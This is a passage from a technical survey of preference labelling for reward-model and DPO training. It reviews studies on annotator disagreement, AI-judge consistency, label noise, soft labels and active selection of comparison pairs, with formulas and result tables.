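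The team then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. Factual errors and other faults in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

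On a divisive pair, every annotator can see a wide quality gap, but because they disagree about which response is better, the average gap can be close to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split is evidence that the responses are equally good. More votes would measure the split more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide whose preferences the trained model should follow.

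Annotators can also be divided on pairs with a wide explicit margin. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not solve this. A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response was much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

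### How consistent AI judges are

One way to test AI judges is to show them the same two responses in both orders and see whether their verdict changes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to ordinary preference training, where developers sample several responses from one policy. Judges contradicted themselves about three times as often on the hard set, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did so in nearly a quarter of cases. People were no more reliable, with contradictions in up to a third of comparisons on complex tasks.

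Newer judges depend less on the order of the responses. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdict in only 2% to 4% of comparisons on two benchmarks when the order was reversed. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 13% on one benchmark and 38% on the other. Some judges were repeatable but not reliable. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when asked the same question again, but reversing the order changed 19% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 37% on the other.

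Some close pairs get stable labels. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of good responses with almost the same average score and had two small OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, but this varied widely by question. The verdict never changed on roughly three in ten questions, while more than a fifth of verdicts went against the majority on another 28%.

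Judges can also be consistently wrong on pairs that should be easy. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave AI judges one correct and one incorrect answer to a maths problem, written by two models of different ability. A bigger difference in ability made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was right, but their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. A developer who pairs a strong model with a weak one to get clear labels could therefore collect confident but wrong labels, and asking the judge again would not reveal the mistakes.

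### Random flips and indifference errors

The simplest form of label noise is a random flip. Suppose annotators form their preferences as the Bradley-Terry model describes but then record the opposite answer with probability e, perhaps through a misclick. The chance that the label favours the first response is then

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p,

where p = σ(m) and m is the true margin. The Fisher information in a yes-or-no label is the squared rate at which its probability changes with m, divided by its variance q(1 − q). Here the probability changes at the rate (1 − 2e)p(1 − p), so one label carries

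((1 − 2e) p(1 − p))² / (q(1 − q)).

Without flips, this reduces to the p(1 − p) of the previous section.

| True margin | No flips | 5% flips | 20% flips | Share left at 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 36% |
| 0.2 (as in A-B) | 0.248 | 0.200 | 0.089 | 36% |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 15% |
| 3.5 (as in A-D) | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 6% |

Random flips remove a larger share of the information from labels on wide pairs than from labels on close ones. The size of a wide margin shows in how rarely the weaker response wins. At a margin of 3.5, the weaker response wins 3% of comparisons without flips. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, it wins 22%, and nearly nine in ten of those wins are mistakes. A label on A-B carries about nine times as much information as one on A-D without flips, but about 50 times as much with 20% flips. For a reward with a single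 feature, the best margin falls from 2.4 without flips to about 2.0 with 5% flips and 1.7 with 20%.

This is consistent with wide pairs having more reliable labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the label on A-D still picks the better response 78% of the time, compared with 53% for A-B. But the developer already expected A to beat D, and the flips make it harder to learn anything more from the label.

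The formula also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and allows for it in training. The ordinary reward-model loss doesn't account for flips, so with enough data the model fits the flipped frequencies as if they were real preferences. At a flip rate of 20%, it would learn a margin of 1.3 for a pair whose true margin is 3.5, though it would still rank the two responses correctly. In DPO, a flipped label on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently gets a weight close to one, so a single mistake can have a large effect.

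Indifference errors have the opposite pattern. Near ties are informative under the Bradley-Terry model because small differences in quality change the share of votes, which is 50% at a margin of zero and 55% at 0.2. If annotators instead choose at random whenever the true margin is below 0.5, the share stays at 50% throughout that range. The information in a label on A-B then falls from 0.248 to zero, while the information in a label on A-D stays at 0.028.

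Labels on near ties do more damage if annotators settle the ties by habit, for example by choosing the longer response. The labels then look consistent, and the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Showing the responses in random order keeps a habit of choosing the first one from favouring either response on average, but it doesn't reduce the bias toward length.

It is hard to tell from existing studies how common indifference errors are. Greater disagreement on closer pairs is not enough evidence of them, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts it even without errors. A better test would collect many votes on close pairs and check whether the share of votes for the better response still changes with small differences in quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found consistent preferences between equally rated responses, which suggests that people can see at least some of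 these differences. Random flips are easier to detect because they cause disagreement even on very wide pairs, although people may also disagree on a wide pair because it is divisive.

### Questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers ran into the problem of annotators who can't tell two options apart before it became prominent in language-model training. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. A popular method, volume removal, selected the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. If the best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect answer would halve the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

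The team proved that an even worse solution, a pair of identical movements, maximises the objective, because every candidate reward function gives each movement a 0.5 probability of being chosen. Volume removal worked in practice only because its optimiser usually got stuck before finding this solution. The team replaced volume removal with mutual information, the quantity behind BALD, which is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer but the person can give it confidently.

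In four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, the new mutual-information method learned faster and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The team then tested it on people, 15 in two of the simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the mutual-information questions significantly easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The samples were small, and comparing two short movements takes much less effort than comparing two long texts.

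The useful easy questions are pairs with a wide true margin whose direction the reward model can't predict. A pair with a wide explicit margin, such as A-D, is easy for the annotator, but the reward model can already predict the answer. In the running example, the useful pairs are most likely to be those that contain C, the response with the least certain score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies the same criterion to robots that start from human demonstrations and then ask questions.

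Bıyık and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the value of each question and had the robot stop once the best remaining question was worth less than its penalty. The penalty can be the time a person needs to answer, which is longer for close pairs. In a test by Feng and colleagues, 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set. If annotators are paid by the hour, near ties would cost about 40% more to label.

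### Response times as a sign of strength

The time a person takes to answer can itself carry information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If u is the difference in utility and a is the height of the threshold, then

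chance of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au)),

average decision time = (a / u) tanh(au).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 2au. Under the second, decisions take longest at a tie, where the average time is a². With a = 1, the average decision takes 1.00 units of time on A-B and 0.54 on A-D.

Response times recover much of the information that wide pairs lose when the annotator reports only a winner. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals u / a. This ratio still measures preference strength when people almost always choose the same option, because a stronger preference leads to a faster answer. With choices alone, a comparison like A-D provides only 11% as much information as an exact tie. With decision times included, the study's bound implies that a set of comparisons in which A-D is the quickest provides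 at least 54% as much information as a set of ties.

The researchers tested this on three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant, simulated further answers, and tried to identify the participant's favourite option within a fixed time. Using both choices and response times gave fewer errors than using choices alone. A method that targeted weak preferences did worst, partly because those questions took longer to answer and partly because there was no way to tell in advance which preferences were weak. Using response times might reduce errors less with real people, since the simulated answers came from the same model used to interpret them.

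This method is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that everything except the decision takes a constant time, but reading time depends on the length of the two responses. Crowdworkers may also stop paying attention or take breaks. *ResponseRank* (2025) nevertheless draws on the same psychological model to learn preference strength for reward models.

### Repeated labels

Asking several annotators about each pair works well against random flips. When 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a majority vote of three raises the chance of choosing the better response from 78% to 88% in A-D, but only from 53% to 54% in A-B. Even without flips, the majority would need about 270 votes on A-B to be right 95% of the time. If the goal is to learn a reward model's weights, those votes would be more useful on different pairs.

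Repeated labels also help developers find careless annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that filtering extra ratings in the same way and removing untrusted annotators raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. But repetition is expensive. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues needed roughly four judgements for each of their 7,118 usable preference pairs, and many of the pairs they discarded were near ties.

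AI judges are cheaper to repeat, but the benefit is limited. Yagubyan found that an average of 11 verdicts were needed for a 95% chance that their majority would match the result of all 50, and 15 on the least stable questions. Even then, the two judges agreed on only 76% of the questions. Repetition averages out a judge's randomness but not its biases, so each pair should at least appear in both orders. Feng and colleagues reduced contradictions by 16% by having the judge write criteria for each question before judging, and by up to 15% by using a panel of judges.

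### A tie option

Annotators who see no difference can say so if the interface lets them. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" button and modelled it with a smallest perceptible difference δ:

P(first preferred) = σ(m − δ), P(second preferred) = σ(−m − δ),

with the remaining probability going to "About Equal". With δ = 1, people would press the button 46% of the time at an exact tie and 6% of the time at a margin of 3.5. In the simulations, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

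Under this model, the "About Equal" button makes labels on wide pairs more informative too. The information in a label rises from 0.25 to 0.29 at an exact tie, but from 0.076 to 0.16 at a margin of 2.4. Responses with a wide margin rarely look equal, so an occasional "About Equal" gives more information about the size of the margin than a forced choice would.

The calculation assumes that annotators use the tie option honestly and that the developer knows δ, which can vary from person to person. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left the tie option out because it lets annotators avoid looking for small differences. Ordinary DPO also needs a winner for every pair, so a developer has to change the loss or discard the ties after paying for them.

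### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certain winner with a probability that depends on the judged gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set this target to t = σ(γg), where g is the difference between the two responses' ratings and γ controls how quickly the target approaches one. In their illustration, a response rated 10 has a target of 0.95 against one rated 1, but only 0.7 against one rated 7. The loss for a pair is

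L = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the margin given by the model in training, the implicit margin in DPO. An ordinary label rewards ever larger values of Δ, however similar the two responses are. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at Δ = γg, so a near tie teaches the model to score the responses almost equally.

Soft labels helped most on noisy human data. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on preferences derived from Reddit votes and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Ordinary DPO lowered the score from 6.84 to 6.49, while soft labels raised it to 7.23. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, soft labels scored 7.53 and DPO scored 7.40. Using the same softened target for every pair gave 7.12, so the improvement seems to come from matching each pair's target to its gap. Soft labels also did better than dropping the small-gap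 pairs.

This method requires a rating for each response or a strength for each preference, and a well-chosen γ. Strength can also enter the loss in other ways. Llama 2's loss subtracts a larger constant from the score difference when the preference is stronger, which trains the reward model to separate those responses further. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade the strength to avoid the cost of human grading. Using a loss like Llama 2's then improved accuracy by 1.3 points on the graded pairs and 0.9 on the full test set. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found no overall gain from such a loss when they trained a reward model from scratch on HelpSteer2, with RewardBench accuracy at 91.5% either way. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when they instead multiplied the loss by the strength, so that a "much better"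 pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

Soft labels may help less once a dataset's near ties have been removed. When Khorasani and colleagues tuned γ on HelpSteer3 for a small model, the largest of the four values they tried, 2.2, worked best. That value sets the target at 0.90 for "slightly better" and 0.99 for "better", which is almost the same as using ordinary labels.

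## Experiments that select pairs to train a reward model

In theory, a near tie is informative if the two responses have very different features and almost worthless if they are near-duplicates. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen et al., 2025) compared near-tie, wide-gap and D-optimal selection in the same experiments.

The team used two sets of prompts from the AI company Anthropic, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) generated the responses, ten for each of 40,000 training prompts. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate pairs and used an acquisition rule to select a batch of 125 to 1,000. Existing open-source reward models, which the team calls golden reward models, labelled the batch in place of people. The team then retrained its own reward model on all the labels so far. That model was a small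 network on top of fixed embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

The test set had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the trained model orders the responses exactly as the golden model does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The other was the best-of-500 reward, which is the golden model's score for the response that the trained model ranks first.

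The comparison covered eight methods. Seven are listed here, and the eighth appears to be random selection.

| Rule | What it selects | Effect of the explicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 | Favours near ties |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest difference in predicted score | Favours wide gaps |
| Design matrix | Pairs with large and varied feature differences | None |
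| Coreset | A small set that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool | No fixed preference |
| BatchBALD | A batch whose labels would tell the most about the model's parameters | Favours near ties only if the model's order is uncertain |
| D-optimal | Pairs with large and varied feature differences, weighted by p(1 − p) | Favours near ties among pairs with similar feature differences |
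| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, counting the labels already collected | The same |

The team first ran the rules on an artificial problem with only two features, which made the choices easy to plot. The true reward had two peaks, and each rule chose 200 comparisons per round among 1,000 random points. Entropy selection mostly paired points with similar rewards. Maximum difference compared the most extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection used some points as anchors and compared each with points in many different places.

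With the language models' responses, both D-optimal rules needed fewer labels than the other methods to reach a given rank correlation or best-of-500 reward. Their results also varied much less across five random seeds than those of the alternatives, which included entropy and maximum difference. The study presents these results as learning curves, with no overall figure for the labels saved. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network made little difference.

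### Why D-optimal selection won

The information in a label is p(1 − p) multiplied by a term for the feature difference. Entropy selection uses only the first factor, and the design-matrix rule uses only the second. D-optimal selection uses both and did better than either, so both factors seem to matter. Maximum difference selection picks the pairs whose predicted rewards are furthest apart, which makes p(1 − p) small.

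D-optimal selection also improved with smaller batches, probably because frequent retraining keeps the predicted probabilities and features up to date. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Small batches are practical for a reward model that retrains in minutes, but human annotators would have to wait for each new batch.

These experiments measure how quickly each rule recovers a golden model's ranking. The labels contain no human mistakes or disagreements, so entropy selection may do better here than it would with human labels. The same could be true of D-optimal selection, which also gives extra weight to ties.

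### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that could combine responses to different prompts, an idea that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) had raised. With most selection methods, the reward model learned faster from these pairs. D-optimal selection still did best, but entropy selection improved the most.

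The paper does not explain this improvement, but a possible reason follows from the information formula. Near ties within a prompt are often near-duplicates, whereas responses to different prompts can have equal scores and very different features. Suppose a feature varies among responses to one prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and its average varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The squared difference between two responses then averages 2 within a prompt and 10 across prompts. An exact tie has the same p(1 − p) in both cases, so a tie across prompts carries about five times as much information.

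Entropy selection gets this benefit without any change to its formula. D-optimal selection had less to gain because it already favored large feature differences within each prompt. Maximum-difference selection can find even wider margins in the larger pool, but the labels for those pairs are easier to predict, which may have offset part of its gain.

It is unclear whether people could reliablyrank responses to different prompts. An annotator might have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good refusal to help with a crime. Shen and colleagues argue that the comparison makes sense if people judge every response on one common scale, and that small changes in wording should rarely affect what counts as helpful. But they acknowledge that the reward could change so sharply between prompts that labels on one prompt would provide little information about another. A golden reward model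 can score any two responses, but if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its training did not determine how scores for different prompts relate.

### Redundant pairs

BALD, which selects pairs on which several versions of a model disagree, can waste labels when it chooses a whole batch at once. Melo, Tigas and colleagues tested this in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). They used about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and revealed each label only when the selection rule chose its pair.

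BALD selected 320 pairs per round, but only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch. Several pairs with the same unfamiliar prompt can all have a high BALD value, even though labeling one might remove much of the uncertainty about the others. On held-out Reddit comparisons, the model trained on BALD's selections was no better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

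Melo and colleagues' own method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

value of a pair = U + βH,

where U is the BALD value and H is the entropy of the selected prompts' distribution in the language model's feature space. A prompt adds more to H if it lies far from those already selected. BAL-PM updates H after every choice within a batch, which is cheap because it requires neither a label nor retraining. It keeps U fixed until the next round.

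BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on the Reddit comparisons. It needed 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries, a type of text that the model had not trained on. A model trained on 24,000 Reddit labels selected by BAL-PM matched one trained on the full set of about 93,000. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when the features came from language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

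The same study tested near-tie selection on human labels. Replacing U with the entropy of the overall prediction, which uncertainty sampling uses, made the results much worse. Both versions had the same term for variety, so redundancy is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely cause is that entropy also selects pairs on which people themselves disagree, and annotators agree only about 60% to 75% of the time on this kind of data. Dropping U and selecting for variety alone also made BAL-PM perform worse.

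D-optimal selection deals with redundancy through the feature differences of the pairs themselves, whereas BAL-PM looks only at prompts. But the version that Shen and colleagues used takes a shortcut. It starts with all the candidates and scores each pair by how quickly the determinant would fall if that pair counted for less. That score is proportional to

p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d,

where d is the pair's feature difference and M is the information from all the candidates together. If a pair is the only candidate that provides information in some direction, this expression equals 1. If there are ten copies of it, each gets 0.1. The shortcut therefore marks down pairs that are common in the pool, but it doesn't lower the score of the second copy once it has chosen the first. The past-aware version adds earlier labels to M, which lowers the score of pairs similar to those labelled in previous rounds.

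### Labelling pairs whose order is uncertain

D-optimal selection can spend labels on a pair whose order the model already knows, if the size of the margin is still uncertain. Zhao and Jun argue that this is wasteful when the goal is to predict which response wins. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |explicit margin|.

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. A negative value means the order is already settled. The choice of pair depends on how wide the developer makes the intervals, as the running example shows.

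| Pair | Explicit margin | Value with a half-width of 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| A-C | 1.6 | −0.58 | 0.44 | 1.46 |
| A-D | 3.5 | −3.14 | −2.78 | −2.42 |
| B-C | 1.4 | −0.36 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| B-D | 3.3 | −2.88 | −2.45 | −2.03 |
| C-D | 1.9 | −0.86 | 0.19 | 1.23 |

With narrow intervals, the rule selects the near tie A-B, as uncertainty sampling does. With intervals of three standard deviations, it ranks all six pairs in the same order as D-optimality. A-D comes last in every column. During training, labels shrink the standard deviations but leave the true margins unchanged, so the rule starts by favouring pairs with poorly known margins and gradually moves towards near ties.

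Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and all the margins are 1 except for one small margin ε. A rule based only on interval width spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. The total grows as d/ε², compared with d + 1/ε² for the greedy rule. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving would be smaller if many pairs were near ties, or if pairs shared weights so that a label on one also helped with others.

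They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using the existing human labels. A frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model supplied the features, and each rule chose 50 pairs at a time. The five baselines were random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal selection, APO and selective sampling. APO picks the pair with the widest confidence interval, while selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out human preferences than all five baselines.

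D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the first result to the fact that D-optimal selection does not use the labels it collects. That explanation is doubtful, because their formula for D-optimal selection includes predicted probabilities, which depend on those labels. The difference in goals may matter more, since D-optimal selection is designed to estimate every weight precisely, even after the order of most pairs is clear.

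Uncertainty sampling did badly in an artificial test by Zhao and Jun. They created 60 easy pairs, each with its own direction in a 15-dimensional feature space, and 40 hard pairs that all shared one direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and learned little about the easy ones. After 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods. A second method from the same paper, which plans whole rounds of labels in advance, settled the most.

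The hard pairs in this test were near-duplicates as well as near ties. Their feature differences were 0.15 times as long as those of the easy pairs, so each label carried about 35 to 40 times less information. The easy pairs had margins of at most 1, where the better response wins at most 73% of the time. The test therefore shows a weakness of choosing near ties without looking at features, but it doesn't support choosing gaps as wide as A-D. The test also counts a pair as settled by comparing its estimated margin with its estimated uncertainty, a measure close to what Zhao and Jun's methods are designed to improve.

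### Ranking items without features

Near-tie selection does better when no two items can be near-duplicates. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated teachers who rank student work by comparing two pieces at a time. There were 5 to 25 pieces, each with its own score and no features, as in the four-item designs of Kahle and colleagues. The team compared entropy selection with random selection, a rule that avoids repeating pairs, and three new rules that estimate how much one more comparison would improve the whole ranking.

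The most successful of the new rules, KG-SSR, tries to separate the scores from each other. It selects the comparison with the largest expected increase in

1 − (average variance of the scores) / (variance of their estimated values).

This value rises when the scores become more certain or when their estimates move further apart. The rule therefore does not consistently select pairs with small margins or pairs with large ones. In the running example, it selects B-C, as D-optimality does.

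Entropy selection recovered the ranking best at every noise level except the highest. Its advantage makes sense because, when scores are well separated, the D-optimal design compares neighbours in the ranking, which are also the closest pairs. The model also averages its predictions over the uncertainty in the scores, so two pieces that nobody has compared with anything can look like a tie. Entropy selection therefore also selects pairs of unfamiliar pieces.

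At the highest noise level, a piece 15 points better than another (the typical spread of the scores) won only about 86% of comparisons. KG-SSR ranked the pieces better than entropy selection at this level. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that entropy selection wastes comparisons there because noise makes many pairs look uncertain. But the difference was small. With ten pieces and 100 comparisons, KG-SSR typically left three of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, and entropy selection left four. Entropy selection still gave more accurate probabilities for each piece's possible ranks.

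The team also replaced some outcomes with coin tosses and measured how many they could replace before each rule put more than 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

| Noise level | Rule | Pairs in the wrong order without coin tosses | Share of coin tosses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Entropy | 0% | 50% |
| 1.25 | KG-SSR | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | Entropy | 4% | 30% |
| 5 | KG-SSR | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | Entropy | 9% | 20% |
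| 10 | KG-SSR | 7% | 0% |

Replacing 30% of outcomes with coin tosses has the same effect as randomly flipping 15% of labels. Random flips do less damage to labels on close pairs, which may be why entropy selection tolerated more flips. The simulation doesn't include indifference errors, which would hurt entropy selection most.

Entropy selection also chose the same pairs repeatedly. With 15 pieces and 450 comparisons, it used only 49% of the possible pairs, compared with 66% for KG-SSR. Making a fifth of the choices at random raised these shares to 72% and 81% but did not improve the final ranking. Repeating a comparison is less wasteful here than in language-model training, because there are only 15 scores to learn and each noisy outcome helps measure the difference between two of them.

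### From accurate rankings to a better policy

None of these studies used its reward model to train a language model. The closest test has the reward model choose among finished responses. Zhao and Jun used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two larger reward models scored the responses that each trained reward model chose. On average, their greedy rule led to higher-scoring choices than all five baselines, with both scoring models and at all three labelling budgets. The improvement was larger over selective sampling than over D-optimal selection, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

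Shen and colleagues' best-of-500 test is more demanding because, with so many responses to choose from, the one that the reward model ranks first is more likely to be overrated. The test also depends mainly on the top of the ranking, whereas Spearman's correlation gives as much weight to mistakes among the worst responses as to mistakes among the best. D-optimal selection did well on both measures, so its advantage isn't limited to ranking poor responses that a trained policy would rarely write.

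Melo and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted human choices. To argue that predictive accuracy matters for a policy, they built a toy problem in which prompts and responses were single numbers. As they added training data, the reward model's predictions improved, and so did the responses it selected. But more data of the same kind will usually improve both, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of changing which pairs a developer labels.

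Choosing among finished responses also doesn't test the reward model on new responses that a policy would write during reinforcement learning. Zhao and Jun don't determine how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

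## Experiments that select by the policy's own margin

With DPO, a developer can also rank unlabelled pairs by the policy's own implicit margin. Two 2024 studies did this and reached opposite conclusions. Muldrew and colleagues labelled the pairs with the largest implicit margins and got better policies than with random pairs. Yang and colleagues found that pairs with the largest margins gave worse results than random pairs, while pairs with the smallest margins gave better results.

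### Two experiments, two answers

Muldrew and colleagues trained two small models. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to finish IMDB movie reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts (the TLDR task). In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 4,000 review openings or 2,048 posts. The selection rule kept 128 of these pairs, and GPT-4 picked the better response in each. The team then reset the policy to its starting point and trained it on all the labels collected so far.

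The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's output to the starting model's output on IMDB and to human-written summaries on TLDR. The rates are averages over nine random seeds, using 1,024 test prompts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest implicit margin | Entropy, then largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
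| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TLDR | 128 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TLDR | 256 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TLDR | 384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| TLDR | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The rule in the last column keeps the prompts for which the policy's text has the highest entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest margins among them. This entropy is high when the policy could answer a prompt in many different ways, and it differs from the entropy of the label. Selecting by text entropy alone did no better than random on IMDB and only slightly better on TLDR, so most of the gain comes from the margin.

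The rules performed alike on the first 128 labels, as expected, since every implicit margin was still zero. On IMDB, the gap at 256 labels was 0.06, much larger than the standard errors, which were below 0.01. On TLDR, the gap took longer to appear and reached 0.04 at 512 labels, with standard errors of about 0.01.

Yang and colleagues started from a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, already preference-trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. It generated eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, and the reward model PairRM supplied the labels. The team selected pairs by margin either within each prompt (the instance level) or across prompts, using one random pair from each (the corpus level). They then compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using both PairRM and GPT-4 as judges. At both levels, policies trained on the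 pairs with the smallest margins did best, and those trained on the pairs with the largest margins did worst.

The corpus-level curves also show that adding some labels made the policy worse. The policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got worse when the team added the remaining 5,000, while the policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins improved when they added the rest. The two 15,000-pair training sets share 10,000 pairs, so the difference between the two policies comes from the 5,000 pairs at each end of the margin range.

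The advantage of small margins lasted over several rounds. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues ran three rounds, each time taking the closest pair for each of 10,000 prompts and labelling the closest half of those pairs. The policy improved in every round, whereas with random pairs it improved for a round or two and then declined.

Muldrew and colleagues did not test the smallest margins, so it is unknown whether near ties would have done even better on their tasks. The studies directly contradict each other on whether the largest margins beat random selection.

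### What a confident mistake is worth

Selecting pairs with large margins is meant to find the policy's confident mistakes, which get large weights in DPO, but it also selects confident correct rankings, which get very small weights. Whether this selection helps depends on how often the policy is wrong.

Let p be the policy's confidence in the response it favours and a the chance that the annotator agrees. The pair's weight is 1 − p if the annotator agrees and p otherwise, so the average squared weight is

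a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p².

For an exact tie this is 0.25 whatever the annotator chooses. If the policy is well calibrated, a equals p and the expression reduces to p(1 − p), the same factor as in the Fisher information, which is largest at a tie. The argument for confident mistakes therefore needs an overconfident policy. A little algebra shows how overconfident: a wide pair has a larger average squared weight than a tie only if

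a < (p + 0.5) / 2,

which is halfway between a coin toss and the policy's own confidence. At a confidence of 0.95, the annotator has to agree less than about 73% of the time. If the annotator agrees with at least 75% of the policy's confident rankings, no level of confidence is high enough.

The result also depends on squaring the weights. Without squaring, the average weight is p − a(2p − 1), which is larger than a tie's weight of 0.5 only if the policy is wrong more often than right.

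| Policy's confidence | Annotator agrees | Average weight | Average squared weight | Part from systematic disagreement | Part from variation in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 63% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 55% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The last two columns use a formula from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which splits the average squared weight into (p − a)² and a(1 − a). The first term comes from a consistent difference between the policy and the annotator, and always pushes the policy in the same direction. The second comes from labels that vary in direction from pair to pair, so much of it may cancel out over many similar pairs.

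Yang and colleagues measured how often PairRM agreed with the policy's ranking. On the largest-margin sets, it agreed on 63.1% of pairs selected within prompts and 60.7% of those selected across prompts, compared with 55.0% and 54.1% on the smallest-margin sets. At 63% agreement, a pair has a larger average squared weight than a tie once the policy's confidence exceeds 0.76. The policy's confidence was probably well above that, because the average margin was 21.5 when the team selected the largest margins both within and across prompts. Their definitions of the margin don't always include the multiplier β, which was 0.1. If 21.5 leaves it out, the margin becomes 2.15 after multiplying by β, which still means a confidence of 0.90.

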